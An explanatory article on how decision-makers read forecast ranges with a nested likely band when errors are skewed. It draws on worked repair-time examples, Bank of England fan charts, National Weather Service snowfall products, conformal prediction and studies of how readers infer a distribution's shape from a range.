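# How decision-makers read forecast ranges with a likely band when errors are skewed

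## What a range with a likely band says, and what skew changes

A range forecast gives an interval of possible values instead of a single number. Many forecasters put a second, narrower interval inside the first and call it "likely" or "most likely". Weather services use this form for snowfall and central banks use it for inflation, and it has spread to forecasts of what AI systems will be able to do and when. The form is easy to read when errors are symmetric, meaning that the quantity is as likely to fall far above the middle of the forecast as far below it. For many quantities, though, the errors are skewed. A repair can't take less than zero time, for example, but it can take a year. The narrow interval then sits off-centre in the wide one, and a reader who assumes symmetry misjudges the longer side of the range.

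In the United States, for example, the National Weather Service's *Snow Amount Potential* page shows three maps for the next three days. One gives a low-end amount, with a 9 in 10 chance that more snow will fall. Another gives a high-end amount, with a 1 in 10 chance of more. The third gives the official forecast, the amount that forecasters judge most likely, which the reader can display as a single figure or a small range. Someone deciding whether to book a snowplough can therefore see a narrow range inside a wide one, with odds stated for both ends of the wide range but none for the narrow one.

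A forecast like this is based on a predictive distribution, which is the set of probabilities the forecaster gives to every possible value of the quantity. An interval's coverage is the share of outcomes the forecaster intends it to contain. The wide interval, called the outer range, often has a coverage of 80 to 95 percent, and the narrower interval inside it, called the likely band, usually has a coverage of about half to two thirds. A percentile is the value below which a given percentage of the predictive distribution lies. The low-end snowfall is thus the 10th percentile and the high-end snowfall the 90th, and the range between them has a coverage of 80 percent, as the National Weather Service explains on another page.

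Labels don't reliably show how much a range covers. One National Weather Service page uses "low end" and "high end" for the 25th and 75th percentiles of a snowfall forecast, a range with 50 percent coverage, but notes that the official product uses the same labels for the 10th and 90th, which gives 80 percent. Economic forecasters also differ in the coverage they choose. According to *Censored Density Forecasts*, a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland, the Congressional Budget Office draws a range that includes two thirds of possible outcomes for the deficit, and Federal Reserve staff show a 70 percent interval. Readers can usually find the coverage in the small print, but the shape of the distribution is harder to find out.

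Shape matters because "the middle" of a distribution can mean several things. The mode is the single most probable value, the median has equal chances on either side, and the mean is the probability-weighted average. In a symmetric distribution with one peak all three coincide. A guide from the same agency, the National Weather Service's *Probabilistic Snowfall*, teaches the format with a forecast for Jackson, Wyoming, of 1 to 4 inches with 2.5 most likely, which is exactly halfway. A right-skewed distribution has a longer tail towards high values, and this usually puts the mode below the median and the median below the mean. (The order can fail for lumpy counts. The number of adults in American households has a long right tail, yet its mean lies below its median.)

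### One repair, two likely bands

Suppose a machine breaks down and the manager asks an engineer how many weeks the repair will take. The engineer's predictive distribution is lognormal, with a median of 12 weeks and a log standard deviation of 0.8. "Lognormal" means that the logarithm of the repair time follows a bell curve, so the uncertainty multiplies or divides the median instead of adding to it or subtracting from it. The repair has a 19 percent chance of taking 24 weeks or more, double the median, and the same chance of taking 6 weeks or less, half the median. The distribution is skewed because double the median is 12 weeks away from it, while half is only 6 weeks away. A log standard deviation of 0.8 corresponds to a typical factor of about 2.2, so roughly two thirds of such repairs take between 5.4 and 26.7 weeks.

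The other values follow from the median, m, and the log standard deviation, s. The mode is m × exp(−s²), or 6.3 weeks, and the mean is m × exp(s²/2), or 16.5 weeks. Any percentile is m × exp(s × z), where z is the same percentile of the standard bell curve. For the 10th and 90th percentiles, z is −1.28 and 1.28, so the 80 percent outer range runs from 4.3 to 33.5 weeks.

An engineer who has to give one number for the repair time could defend the mode (6.3), the median (12) or the mean (16.5), but they lead to very different expectations. The mode is the most likely single value, yet the repair has a 79 percent chance of taking longer than that. It has a 34 percent chance of taking longer than the mean.

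The engineer now wants to add a likely band with 50 percent coverage. Many bands have that coverage, including "up to 12 weeks" and "12 weeks or more", so forecasters need a further rule to choose one. They commonly use one of two. An equal-tailed band leaves out the same probability above it as below it, so the engineer would run it from the 25th percentile to the 75th. A shortest band is the narrowest interval with the given coverage. To build it, the engineer starts at the mode, where the curve peaks, and moves both ends outwards, keeping the curve equally high at the two ends, until half the probability lies between them.

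| | Equal-tailed band | Shortest band |
|---|---|---|
| Weeks | 7.0 to 20.6 | 3.1 to 13.1 |
| Width in weeks | 13.6 | 10.0 |
| Chance of a shorter repair | 25% | 4% |
| Chance of a longer repair | 25% | 46% |
| Holds the mode (6.3)? | no | yes |
| Holds the median (12)? | yes | yes |
| Holds the mean (16.5)? | yes | no |

Both bands are correct, since they come from the same beliefs and the engineer could label either one "50 percent likely". But a manager who relies on the shortest band and hires a replacement machine until week 13 has nearly an even chance of needing it for longer and paying for the extra time. The equal-tailed band leaves out the single most likely value, which is odd for a band labelled "likely".

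The rule also affects the outer range. The shortest band starts at 3.1 weeks, below the bottom of the 4.3 to 33.5 week range, so it would not fit inside that range on a chart. An engineer who wants it to fit has to build the outer range by the shortest rule too. The shortest 80 percent range runs from 1.7 to 24.0 weeks, with a 19 percent chance of a longer repair and less than a 1 percent chance of a shorter one. Its top is 24 weeks instead of 33.5, although the underlying forecast is the same.

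The Bank of England publishes its inflation forecast as a fan chart, a line chart in which nested shaded bands show the forecast and widen with time. In *The Inflation Report projections* (1998), Britton, Fisher and Whitley explained how the Bank drew the bands. Staff started with a two-piece normal distribution, which joins halves of two different bell curves at the mode. They widened the darkest band around the mode, keeping the probability density equal at its two edges, until it held 10 percent of the probability. They then added pairs of bands until the fan held 90 percent. This method gives the shortest range that holds each share of the probability. Britton, Fisher and Whitley warned that when the risks are heavily unbalanced, the mean and the median may fall outside the darkest band.

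Wallis (1999), in *Asymmetric density forecasts of inflation and the Bank of England's fan chart*, redrew the chart with equal-tailed bands and argued that his version better reflected how much of the risk lay above the inflation target. He also objected to the Bank's reasoning for preferring the mode. That preference makes sense under an "all-or-nothing" view of error, in which a small error is as bad as a large one, but he thought this view was unrealistic for inflation.

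Statisticians have since added an argument about incentives. For equal-tailed bands, someone who pays or ranks forecasters can use a scoring rule under which forecasters do best, on average, by reporting the band they believe in. *Scoring Interval Forecasts* (Brehmer and Gneiting, 2020) proves that no such rule exists for shortest bands across classes of distributions that matter in practice. The paper also shows that the two kinds of band agree for symmetric distributions with a single peak and generally differ otherwise.

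An equal-tailed band also stays equal-tailed when the scale changes, but the shortest band may not stay the shortest. If the engineer works in logarithms, where the distribution is symmetric, both rules give the same band. Converted back to weeks, that band runs from 7.0 to 20.6 and is still equal-tailed, but another band with the same probability is shorter.

Brehmer and Gneiting show how far the rules for choosing a band can diverge, using a quantity whose most probable value is zero and whose larger values are progressively less probable. The shortest band starts at zero, while the equal-tailed band leaves out the most probable values, those nearest zero. The shortest band therefore suits a reader who wants to know where the outcome is most likely to land. The equal-tailed band is safer for a reader who worries about overruns, because the outcome is no more likely to fall above it than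 below it.

Some charts include no judgement about skew. Dhami, Goldby and colleagues (2025), in *Monetary policymaking at the Bank of England in uncertain times*, announced that the Bank would keep its fan charts for now and base them on past forecast errors, while its policy committee would describe the balance of risks in words. Readers have to combine the chart and the text themselves.

### Skew and one-sided error

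So far the engineer has made no mistake. A skewed predictive distribution can be perfectly calibrated, meaning that outcomes occur as often as the stated probabilities imply. One-sided error, usually called bias, is a fault in which forecasts miss mostly in the same direction, and more often than the forecaster's own probabilities imply. It shows up only in a record of many forecasts, unlike skew, which is a property of a single forecast.

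A 50 percent band should miss half the time. The boundary effect is calling a forecast right if the outcome fell inside its interval and wrong if it fell outside, whatever the stated coverage. This quickly makes a calibrated forecaster look bad. Skew can also put most of the misses on one side. If the engineer publishes shortest bands, 91 percent of the misses will be overruns. If the repairs are independent, the probability that five misses in a row are all overruns is 63 percent with shortest bands but 3 percent with equal-tailed bands, where such a run would be a fair reason for suspicion. A manager therefore needs to know which rule the engineer used to judge whether such a run is suspicious.

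A second engineer publishes the equal-tailed band of 7.0 to 20.6 weeks, which is too optimistic because the true median is 19 weeks, not 12. Repairs will overrun this band 46 percent of the time, as often as they overrun the first engineer's shortest band. The misses differ only at the lower end, where 11 percent of the second engineer's repairs finish before the band starts, against 4 percent of the first's, a difference of less than one repair in ten. From counts of hits and misses alone, the manager would need roughly a hundred repairs to tell the calibrated engineer from the biased one.

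Full predictive distributions make calibration easier to check. An evaluator can find the percentile of each outcome within its forecast distribution. Over a long run of calibrated forecasts, these percentiles should spread evenly, with a quarter of them in each quarter of the distribution, however skewed the individual forecasts were. The second engineer would fail this check fairly soon, because 72 percent of the repairs would land above the stated median.

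Even so, the check takes time. Wallis (2004), in *An Assessment of Bank of England and National Institute Inflation Forecast Uncertainties*, ran it on the Bank's 22 one-year-ahead forecasts that had outcomes. The Bank had given 13 of them an upward skew, five none and four a downward skew. The quarters of the forecast distribution, from lowest to highest, contained 4, 6, 9 and 3 outcomes. The average error against the forecast means was 0.01 percentage points, so Wallis found no bias. Against the modes, which were 0.075 points lower on average, the same forecasts would have looked slightly too low. He did find that the distributions were too wide, because 15 of the 22 outcomes fell in the middle half.

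But all three outcomes in the top quarter came in 2003. At the end of 2002, an observer would have seen 18 outcomes, none in the top quarter, which looks very much like one-sided error. Overlap between forecasts helps produce such runs, because a surprise that upsets one year-ahead forecast usually upsets the next quarter's as well. For the same reason, 22 outcomes from overlapping forecasts carry less information than 22 independent ones.

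With a single-number forecast, the reader may not even know whether the number is a mean, a median or a mode. If a calibrated engineer always reports the mode, repairs will overrun the forecast by 10 weeks on average, and nothing in the list of errors will distinguish this from optimism. In *Testing Forecast Rationality for Measures of Central Tendency*, Dimitriadis, Patton and Schmidt (2019) studied nearly 4,000 answers to a Federal Reserve Bank of New York survey that asks people what they believe their annual earnings will be in four months. The question does not specify a mean, a median or a mode. If people report means, their errors should average zero and be unrelated to anything they knew at the time. If they report medians, outcomes should fall above and below the forecasts equally often. The answers failed both tests but passed a new test the researchers devised for modes. People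 therefore seem to have named their most likely earnings, and what looked like bias may be the result of skew.

Passing a test does not prove that forecasts are modes, and a forecaster with a poor record could always claim afterwards to have been reporting modes. Tests can sometimes rule that claim out. When Dimitriadis and colleagues split the sample, the forecasts of younger people with below-median incomes failed whether treated as means, medians, modes or any blend of the three, so skew does not explain that group's failure.

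A run of misses can also come from one large surprise. The Bank of England's *Forecast Evaluation Report* (2026) examines point forecasts that the Bank describes as "modal", so some lopsidedness in their errors could be harmless. Inflation peaked at 11.1 percent in late 2022, more than 8 percentage points above the forecasts of mid-2021. Staff re-ran the forecasts using the later path of energy prices, which accounted for around half of the gap. Other global factors explained most of the rest. The same method could not fully explain why medium-term forecasts of inflation and wage growth were then repeatedly too low. The Bank looks for the causes of those later misses in its own models and in possible lasting changes in how firms set prices and wages.

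## How forecasters build the two bands from past errors

The engineer's bands came from a complete curve of probabilities. Many forecasters have only a single number, the point forecast, and a record of their past errors. They can build both bands from that record, but they have to decide early whether to keep the plus and minus signs of the errors. The bands can extend farther on one side of the point forecast than the other only if they keep the signs.

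### Ten past repairs

An error is the outcome minus the forecast, so a repair that takes 15 weeks after a forecast of 12 has an error of +3. Suppose another engineer has only the errors from ten past repairs and no curve in mind. The errors, in weeks from lowest to highest, are −3, −1, 1, 2, 3, 4, 6, 8, 12 and 20. The point forecast for the next repair is 12 weeks.

The engineer keeps the signs of the errors, finds their percentiles, and adds these to the 12-week forecast. For a 50 percent likely band, the 25th percentile is the third-lowest error (1) and the 75th is the third-highest (8), so the band runs from 13 to 20 weeks. For an 80 percent outer range, the 10th percentile falls between the two lowest errors and the 90th between the two highest. The midpoints of those pairs are −2 and 16, so the range runs from 10 to 28 weeks.

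The engineer ignores the sign of each error and uses the same distance in both directions. Half the errors are smaller than 3.5 weeks, so the likely band is 12 plus or minus 3.5 weeks. Eight of the ten are smaller than 10 weeks, which gives an outer range of 12 plus or minus 10 weeks.

| | Signs kept | Signs dropped |
|---|---|---|
| Likely band (50%) | 13 to 20 weeks | 8.5 to 15.5 weeks |
| Outer range (80%) | 10 to 28 weeks | 2 to 22 weeks |
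| Past errors below the likely band | 2 | 0 |
| Past errors above the likely band | 2 | 5 |
| Likely band holds the point forecast? | no | yes |

The unsigned band has the right coverage for the past record, since half the errors fall inside it. But all five misses are overruns, which a manager can't tell from a band centred on 12 weeks.

The signed band leaves out the forecast it was meant to surround. The engineer may be too optimistic, since the median error is +3.5 weeks, or may be reporting the modes of right-skewed distributions. Ten errors are too few to tell which. If the engineer believes the optimism is now corrected, a compromise is to subtract the median error from every past error before reading off the percentiles. That gives a likely band of 9.5 to 16.5 weeks, which includes the forecast and still extends further above it than below.

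A range built from signed errors is also more sensitive to a single error in a small sample. If the worst overrun had been 40 weeks instead of 20, the top of the signed outer range would rise from 28 weeks to 38, but the unsigned range would not change. The signed method sets each end of the range from the few errors on that side, while the unsigned method uses all ten errors to set one distance.

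### Eleven years of economic forecasts

Becker, Krüger and Schienle (2025), in *Simple Macroeconomic Forecast Distributions for the G7 Economies*, compared the two methods on the International Monetary Fund's forecasts of growth and inflation in seven large economies. For each country, they took the errors of the previous 11 years and sorted them from smallest to largest, ignoring their signs. They used the sixth error as the half-width of the 50 percent interval and the ninth as the half-width of the 80 percent interval. If the interval for a more distant date was narrower than the one for a nearer date, they averaged the two, because uncertainty should not shrink further into the future.

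They chose between the methods using forecasts of two quantities at four horizons for 2001 to 2012. Across these eight combinations, the unsigned 80 percent intervals contained between 64 and 76 percent of outcomes, and the signed ones between 54 and 70 percent. The unsigned 50 percent intervals contained 40 to 56 percent, and the signed ones 31 to 54 percent. The methods scored about the same on a measure that penalises both wide intervals and misses.

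Counting explains much of the difference in coverage. Eleven past errors divide the number line into 12 gaps, and if the next error comes from the same process, it is equally likely to land in any of them. The signed 80 percent interval runs from the second-lowest error to the second-highest and covers 8 of the 12 gaps, or 67 percent. The unsigned interval covers 9 of the 12, or 75 percent. Signed intervals would therefore be too narrow even if the process never changed.

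Past bias often doesn't persist. The Fund overestimated American inflation for most of the early years in the sample, so the signed intervals shifted downwards, but inflation then repeatedly came in above the forecasts. Growth forecasts around the financial crisis had a similar problem. For 2008 and 2009, when growth fell far short of the forecasts, the signed intervals leaned downwards in only four of the seven countries. For 2010 they leaned downwards in five, but growth mostly beat the forecasts. A forecaster may also notice a past bias and correct it, and an interval that corrects for it again will then be wrong in the other direction.

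Becker and colleagues therefore used only the size of each past error and ignored its sign. They accept that this assumes symmetric errors, and that it would be the worse choice if the errors were skewed and the sample were large. Their result concerns how much can be learned from 11 annual errors, and is not evidence that economic risks are balanced. Intervals built this way contained close to the intended share of outcomes over 2013 to 2023 as a whole, but in the pandemic years and their aftermath they contained clearly fewer than the rival models' intervals did.

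### The Bank of England's two-piece curve

From 1993 until early 1996, the Bank of England also ignored the signs of its past errors. It drew a band around its central inflation forecast that extended one average absolute error above and below. Britton and colleagues wrote that inflation would normally have landed inside the band just over half the time. They objected that the band did not reflect the risks that the Bank's staff and governors had discussed at length. The Bank replaced it with the fan chart, using past errors as a starting point for the width and judgement to set the skew.

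The two-piece normal distribution behind the chart has a mode m, a spread a below the mode and a spread b above it. Its density at a value x is:

- A × exp(−(x − m)² / (2a²)) when x is below m
- A × exp(−(x − m)² / (2b²)) when x is m or above

Here A = √(2/π) / (a + b), which makes the total probability one. The two halves have the same height where they meet, so each half's share of the probability is proportional to its spread, with a / (a + b) below the mode and b / (a + b) above it. The mean is m + √(2/π) × (b − a), where √(2/π) is about 0.8.

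If the mode of an inflation forecast is 2 percent, and the spread is 1 percentage point below the mode and 2 points above it, the mean is 2.8 percent and the median is 2.64 percent. Two thirds of the probability lies above the mode.

The Bank of England's Monetary Policy Committee, which sets UK interest rates, worked out the skew by assessing risks one at a time. In 1997, for example, several building societies (mutually owned mortgage lenders) became banks, and their members received windfalls. The Bank expected people to spend only a small part of the money in the first year, but thought they were much more likely to spend more than that than less. For lopsided risks like this, staff used a model to estimate how much a plausible alternative assumption would change the inflation forecast. The committee gave the alternative a probability, and staff multiplied the change in the forecast by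 that probability.

Suppose the committee sees a 1 in 4 chance of an energy shock that would add 2.4 percentage points to inflation, and a 1 in 5 chance of a wage surge that would add 1 point. Weighted by probability, these contribute 0.6 and 0.2 points, or 0.8 in total. The Bank used this total as the gap between the mean and the mode, because a probability-weighted average of the alternatives is a mean. It calculated a starting variance from the forecast errors of the previous ten years, and the committee could raise or lower it. If the committee chooses a standard deviation of 1.54 points, the only spreads that fit both that and the 0.8-point gap are about 1 and 2, as in the example above.

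The darkest band of the chart was the shortest band for its coverage, so it always contained the mode but reached further on the longer side of the distribution. It was therefore not centred on the mode or the median. In the example, it runs from 1.87 to 2.25 percent and contains neither the median nor the mean. Widened by the same rule to 50 percent coverage, it runs from 1.33 to 3.35 percent, with a 17 percent chance of inflation below the band and a 33 percent chance of inflation above it. The example is heavily skewed, though, and Britton and colleagues noted that the mode usually lay close to the middle of the darkest band.

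It is hard to tell how much the committee's judgement of skew helped. Bank of England staff warned in *Assessing the MPC's fan charts* (2005) that, with so few charts to check, they could hardly distinguish forecasting ability from luck. *Forecasting Macroeconomic Risks in the UK* (Aikman, Bidder and colleagues, 2025) found the inflation charts fairly well calibrated and the growth charts less so. It compared the charts with quantile regressions, which use current conditions, such as oil prices and inflation expectations, to estimate each percentile separately. The regressions did better in some respects, especially in the tails, so the data contained some information about lopsided risks that the charts did not reflect.

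The Bank of England has since stopped putting judgement about skew into its charts. Its *Monetary Policy Report* (April 2026), published when conflict in the Middle East was making energy prices highly uncertain, set out three scenarios and no central forecast, so staff had nothing to build a likely band around. Taylor, in *Central reservations*, a speech at the Bank, called this unusual and could find only one recent precedent, in May 2020.

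### Snowfall and the "most likely" amount

The US National Weather Service estimates uncertainty from an ensemble, a set of computer forecasts made with different models or slightly different starting conditions. In *The Winter 2014-2015 NWS Probabilistic Storm Total Snowfall Forecast Experiment*, Radell, Waldstreicher and colleagues described a method that four local offices tried. The agency's national Weather Prediction Center turned 62 computer forecasts into a predictive distribution for each point on the map. Local forecasters shifted the whole distribution to centre it on their own official snowfall total. They then published the 10th percentile as the minimum, the 90th as the maximum and the official total as "most likely".

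The "most likely" label fits if the distribution is symmetric. Suppose instead that the ensemble distribution is lognormal, with a median of 6 inches, the same log standard deviation as the repair, and therefore a mode of 3.2 inches. If forecasters shift it up by 2 inches so that the median matches an official total of 8, they would call 8 inches "most likely" even though the mode is only 5.2. Shifting it down to match an official total of 3 inches would put the 10th percentile below zero, which is impossible for snow.

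Radell and colleagues thought the official total should ideally be the mode of the distribution, as it is in the version described in *The NWS Probabilistic Snowfall Forecast Experiment*, a review of the 2016–17 winter. The Weather Prediction Center fits a two-piece normal distribution, which meteorologists call "binormal". According to its *About WPC's Probabilistic Winter Precipitation Forecast (PWPF) Products*, the official forecast is the mode, the ensemble supplies the variance, and the forecast's rank among the ensemble members determines the skew.

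This guarantees that the forecast is the curve's most likely value, but it can skew the curve in the wrong direction. Suppose forecasters expect 10 inches, 85 percent of the ensemble members predict less, and the ensemble has a standard deviation of 3 inches. If the curve keeps 85 percent of its probability below 10 inches, its 10th percentile is 2.8 inches and its 90th is only about a third of an inch above the forecast. So when forecasters expect a bigger storm than the models predict, the chart's range barely extends above their forecast.

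In *Exploring new techniques for WPC's Probabilistic Winter Precipitation Forecasts*, Veenhuis (2024) reported that setting the mode to the official forecast often gave a heavy lower tail and a sharp drop just above the forecast. A right-skewed distribution with its mode somewhat below the official forecast tended to match the observed snowfall better. This is the most direct evidence on the label, and it counts against it, because the official forecast was often a reasonable central figure but the most probable amount was usually a little lower.

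Even where the official amount is the mode, the label "most likely" doesn't show how likely a larger amount is. *Implementation and Preliminary Assessment of PQPF Guidance* (Lee, Santos and colleagues, 2018) describes the same method for rainfall. The "most likely" amount could fall anywhere from the 12th to the 88th percentile, so the chance of more rain than that could be as high as 88 percent in one storm and as low as 12 percent in another. In early checks, about 80 percent of outcomes fell between the 10th and 90th percentiles, as intended, but about 15 percent fell above that range, leaving about 5 percent below it. During a flood in South Florida in June 2017, the 90th percentile peaked at 5 to 7 inches on the southwest coast, but more than 20 inches fell near Marco Island.

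*2016–19 Verification of the National Weather Service Probabilistic Snowfall Program* found that when local offices added their own forecast, the resulting ranges were narrower than the national ones and contained fewer of the outcomes.

Veenhuis tested a replacement that doesn't rely on fitting a standard curve. It uses past snowfall to correct the ensemble's probabilities. Separately, it uses past cases to estimate how much snow fell after official forecasts of each size, which in effect preserves whether those forecasts were too high or too low. When the official forecast is unusually high relative to the ensemble, the method stretches only the upper tail. For next-day forecasts across the contiguous United States from October 2023 to January 2024, it scored better than the operational method at every snowfall threshold, though results in the eastern region were mixed. In a case of lake-effect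 snow, which falls in narrow, intense bands, the operational method gave a clearer warning of extreme amounts, although Veenhuis thought that method would probably have scored as overconfident.

The National Weather Service has changed both the system and some of the wording. Its *Service Change Notice 26-75* (2026) announced that a new national website, due to become operational around 1 October 2026, would show the official forecast as the "expected amount". If the computer probabilities are inconsistent with that amount, the system adjusts them to fit, according to the agency's *Probabilistic Precipitation Portal*. The word "expected" doesn't imply that the amount is the mode, but statisticians use it for the mean, and the official forecast may not be the mean either. Forecasters can also show the expected amount as a range from the 25th to the 75th percentile. That range can exclude the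 official amount, just as the engineer's signed band excluded 12 weeks.

### Intervals that learn to lean

Conformal prediction, a family of methods, uses the count of gaps to guarantee a minimum coverage. With 11 unsigned errors and a target of 80 percent, the ninth-smallest error gives only 75 percent coverage, so the conformal rule takes the tenth, which covers 10 of the 12 gaps, or 83 percent. In general, for a coverage of c and n past errors, the forecaster multiplies c by n + 1, rounds up, and takes the error with that rank. The next outcome then falls inside the interval with probability at least c. The proof assumes only that the cases are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. The guarantee holds even if the point forecasts are poor, but the intervals will then be wide.

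The usual conformal interval is symmetric because it uses the size of past errors but not their sign. Marques and Graziadei (2026), in *Skew-adaptive conformal prediction*, allow the two sides to differ in length while keeping the coverage guarantee. Their interval runs from f − r × s × exp(−g) to f + r × s × exp(g), where f is the point forecast, s is the typical size of an error in similar cases, g is the tilt, and r is a factor that widens or narrows the whole interval. A positive g lengthens the upper side and shortens the lower one.

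The forecaster trains one model to produce f and another to predict the size of its errors, s. The forecaster then divides the signed errors by s, compresses the largest with the inverse hyperbolic sine, and trains a third model on the results to produce g. To set r, the forecaster takes past cases that were not used to train any of the models and finds, for each one, the smallest r that would have brought the outcome inside the interval. The forecaster then applies the conformal counting rule to these values.

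For a repair with f = 12 weeks, s = 5, g = 0.35 and r = 1.2, the interval runs from 7.8 to 20.5 weeks, with the upper side twice as long as the lower. Unlike a band built from raw signed errors, this kind of interval always contains the point forecast. The tilt can differ from case to case, so repairs that depend on imported parts could have a long upper side while routine ones stay nearly symmetric. On a variety of datasets, Marques and Graziadei found that this method gave narrower intervals for the same target coverage than either the symmetric method or a conformal version of quantile regression.

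The guarantee is an average over all cases, so an 80 percent interval can cover routine repairs nearly always and difficult ones much less often. It also depends on exchangeability, which fails when a forecaster's bias changes over time, as it did with the Fund's inflation forecasts. The guarantee counts misses on both sides together, so an 80 percent interval would satisfy it even if every miss were an overrun. A forecaster who wants at most a 10 percent chance of a miss on each side can apply the counting rule to the signed errors, once for each end. With 11 errors, the range must then run from the lowest error on record to the highest, and with fewer than nine the rule can't give a finite range.

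## What shape readers infer from numbers and charts

A forecast with an outer range and a likely band gives the reader four numbers. For the repair with a median of 12 weeks, the equal-tailed version has an outer range of 4.3 to 33.5 weeks and a likely band of 7.0 to 20.6. Many distributions fit those four numbers, so a reader who wants to know the chance of a 25-week repair, or a year-long one, has to assume a shape for the distribution. In experiments, people who saw identical numbers assumed very different shapes.

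### What four numbers leave open

If the forecast states only that the outer range holds 80 percent of outcomes and the likely band 50 percent, then all, some or none of the 20 percent outside the outer range could lie above 33.5 weeks. The chance of a repair longer than 20.6 weeks could be anything from zero to 50 percent.

The engineer can narrow this down a good deal by adding that both intervals are equal-tailed. The reader then knows how much probability each stretch contains and can divide that probability by the stretch's length.

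| Stretch (weeks) | Probability | Length (weeks) | Probability per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 to 7.0 | 15% | 2.7 | 5.6% |
| 7.0 to 20.6 | 50% | 13.6 | 3.7% |
| 20.6 to 33.5 | 15% | 12.9 | 1.2% |

The skew is now visible because probability is densest just below the likely band, where the mode lies, and thinnest above it. A reader who thinks in ratios can recover the median, since 7.0 × 20.6 and 4.3 × 33.5 both come to about 144, and the square root of 144 is 12. That is a lot to expect of a manager deciding how long to hire a machine.

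Even then, the reader knows that one repair in ten will take longer than 33.5 weeks, but not how much longer. The same four numbers fit whether those long repairs finish at times spread evenly between week 33.5 and week 40 or between week 33.5 and week 150. The average time past week 33.5, counting all repairs, is 0.3 weeks in the first case and 5.8 weeks in the second.

### What assuming symmetry costs

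Suppose the manager looks only at the likely band and fits a normal curve, which is symmetric and bell-shaped. Its centre is the midpoint of the band, 13.8 weeks. In a normal curve, a quarter of the probability lies more than 0.674 standard deviations above the centre. The top of the band is 6.8 weeks above the midpoint, so the standard deviation is 10.1 weeks. On this curve, the chance of a repair longer than 33.5 weeks is about 2.5 percent, compared with 10 percent in the engineer's forecast.

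A manager who fits the curve to the outer range gets a centre of 18.9 weeks and a standard deviation of 11.4 weeks. Another manager might assume that every week in the outer range is equally likely and that no outcome can fall outside it.

| Chance that the repair takes | Engineer's forecast | Normal curve fitted to likely band | Normal curve fitted to outer range | Flat across outer range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
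| less than 0 weeks | 0% | 9% | 5% | 0% |
| more than 12 weeks | 50% | 57% | 73% | 74% |
| more than 20.6 weeks | 25% | 25% | 44% | 44% |
| more than 33.5 weeks | 10% | 2.5% | 10% | 0% |
| more than 52 weeks | 3.3% | under 0.01% | 0.2% | 0% |

The manager who starts from the likely band is roughly right about ordinary delays but badly underestimates the chance of long ones, putting the chance of a repair of more than a year at about 1 in 13,000 when it is about 1 in 30. The manager who starts from the outer range expects ordinary delays to be much worse than they are and still nearly rules out a repair that long. Both normal curves also assign some probability to negative repair times, which is a reason to doubt them.

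The error looks larger when measured in money. Suppose each week past week 33.5 costs $10,000 in lost orders. Under the engineer's forecast, the average loss per repair is about $19,000, because the few long repairs can be very long. The normal curve fitted to the likely band gives an average loss of about $1,000. The curve fitted to the outer range has the right chance of passing week 33.5, but its tail falls away too fast, so it gives an average loss of about $5,000. A manager who relied on either of these lower figures would turn down fairly priced insurance against long delays.

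### Flat, central and U-shaped readings

Readers vary substantially in the distribution they picture behind a numerical range, and not all of them assume a bell curve, according to three studies in *At Home on the Range?* (Dieckmann, Peters and Gregory, 2015). Some take every value in the range to be equally likely, some think the middle is likeliest, and others see a U shape, with the ends likelier than the middle. Hart, Maxim and colleagues (2019) describe these readings in *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments*, their advice to the European Food Safety Authority. Someone who read the repair forecast as U-shaped would expect the machine back either very soon or very late. In the studies, the pattern of readings was similar whether the range described an outcome or a probability.

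Dieckmann and colleagues found that the shape people inferred depended partly on their numeracy, or skill with numbers, and partly on the display. More numerate people were more likely to see a roughly normal distribution, as were people whose forecast included a best estimate as well as the range. Simple graphs made people's readings more alike.

In those studies the forecaster wanted readers to infer a roughly normal shape, so these are improvements. For a skewed forecast, the same cues could mislead. A reader given a best estimate of 12 weeks can correctly infer that the middle matters more than the ends, but one who also imagines a bell curve will underestimate the chance of long delays. A careful reader might notice that 12 is much nearer to 4.3 than to 33.5 and infer a longer upper tail. The finding that a best estimate encourages a normal reading doesn't show how many people would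 notice this.

*Seeing What You Want to See* (Dieckmann, Gregory and colleagues, 2017) reports two studies in which people's motives affected the distribution they saw behind an ambiguous range. It suggests judging a display partly by how much it encourages this. In the repair example, a manager who has promised customers a quick return could focus on the lower half of the range, and one who wants the budget for a new machine could focus on the top. If the forecast gave only the ends of the range, neither reading would contradict it. An explicit statement such as "1 chance in 4 of more than 20.6 weeks" would leave less open to interpretation.

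People may also report beliefs that are more concentrated around the middle of a range than the ones they hold. Crosetto, Filippin and colleagues (2020) had people bid in an auction against a random opponent, and told them that the opponent's bid was equally likely to fall anywhere in a given range. They then paid people to report accurately what the opponent might bid, but many still reported beliefs with a single peak inside the range. The researchers ruled out misunderstanding of the flat distribution, and suspected that people generally shift towards the centre when they report what they believe. Some forecast readers who tell surveys that values near the middle are most likely may therefore believe that the likelihoods are more even.

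### How the coverage of an interval changes the shape

A forecaster can choose an interval's coverage but not the reader's numeracy or motives. Rinne and Mazzocco (2013), in *Inferring uncertainty from interval estimates*, tested the effect of coverage. They gave 200 university students the average yearly rainfall of four imaginary towns, each with an interval around it. A typical forecast gave an average of 30 inches and a 95 percent chance that any year's total would be within 12 inches of that average. The other three intervals had coverages of 90, 75 and 60 percent.

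For each interval, the students estimated the chance that next year's rainfall would be within 3, 6 and 9 inches of the average. All four intervals came from about the same normal curve, with a standard deviation of 6 inches, so the correct answers were always about 38, 68 and 86 percent. Rinne and Mazzocco left out six students whose answers were incomplete or incoherent. They matched each of the other students' sets of three answers to the normal curve, a curve with a sharper peak or a flat one, whichever fit best.

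| Interval shown | Normal fits best | Sharper peak fits best | Flat fits best | Chance of being within 6 inches, by simple proportion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% within 5 inches | 79 | 83 | 32 | 72% |
| 75% within 7 inches | 78 | 68 | 48 | 64% |
| 90% within 10 inches | 54 | 55 | 85 | 54% |
| 95% within 12 inches | 38 | 62 | 94 | 48% |

The students' estimates were fairly accurate for the 60 and 75 percent intervals and too low for the wider ones. After seeing the 95 percent interval, a student of average numeracy put the chance of being within 6 inches at 58 percent instead of 68. Even the students whose answers best fitted a normal curve imagined one that was too wide, with an average standard deviation of 7.8 inches.

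The last column of the table suggests why some students read the interval as flat. If 95 percent of years fall within 12 inches, a student in a hurry may assume that half the distance holds half the probability, or about 48 percent. Students whose answers about the 95 percent interval best fitted a flat shape averaged about 48 percent on this question. The same shortcut causes much less error with a narrower interval, because a normal curve is nearly level around its peak.

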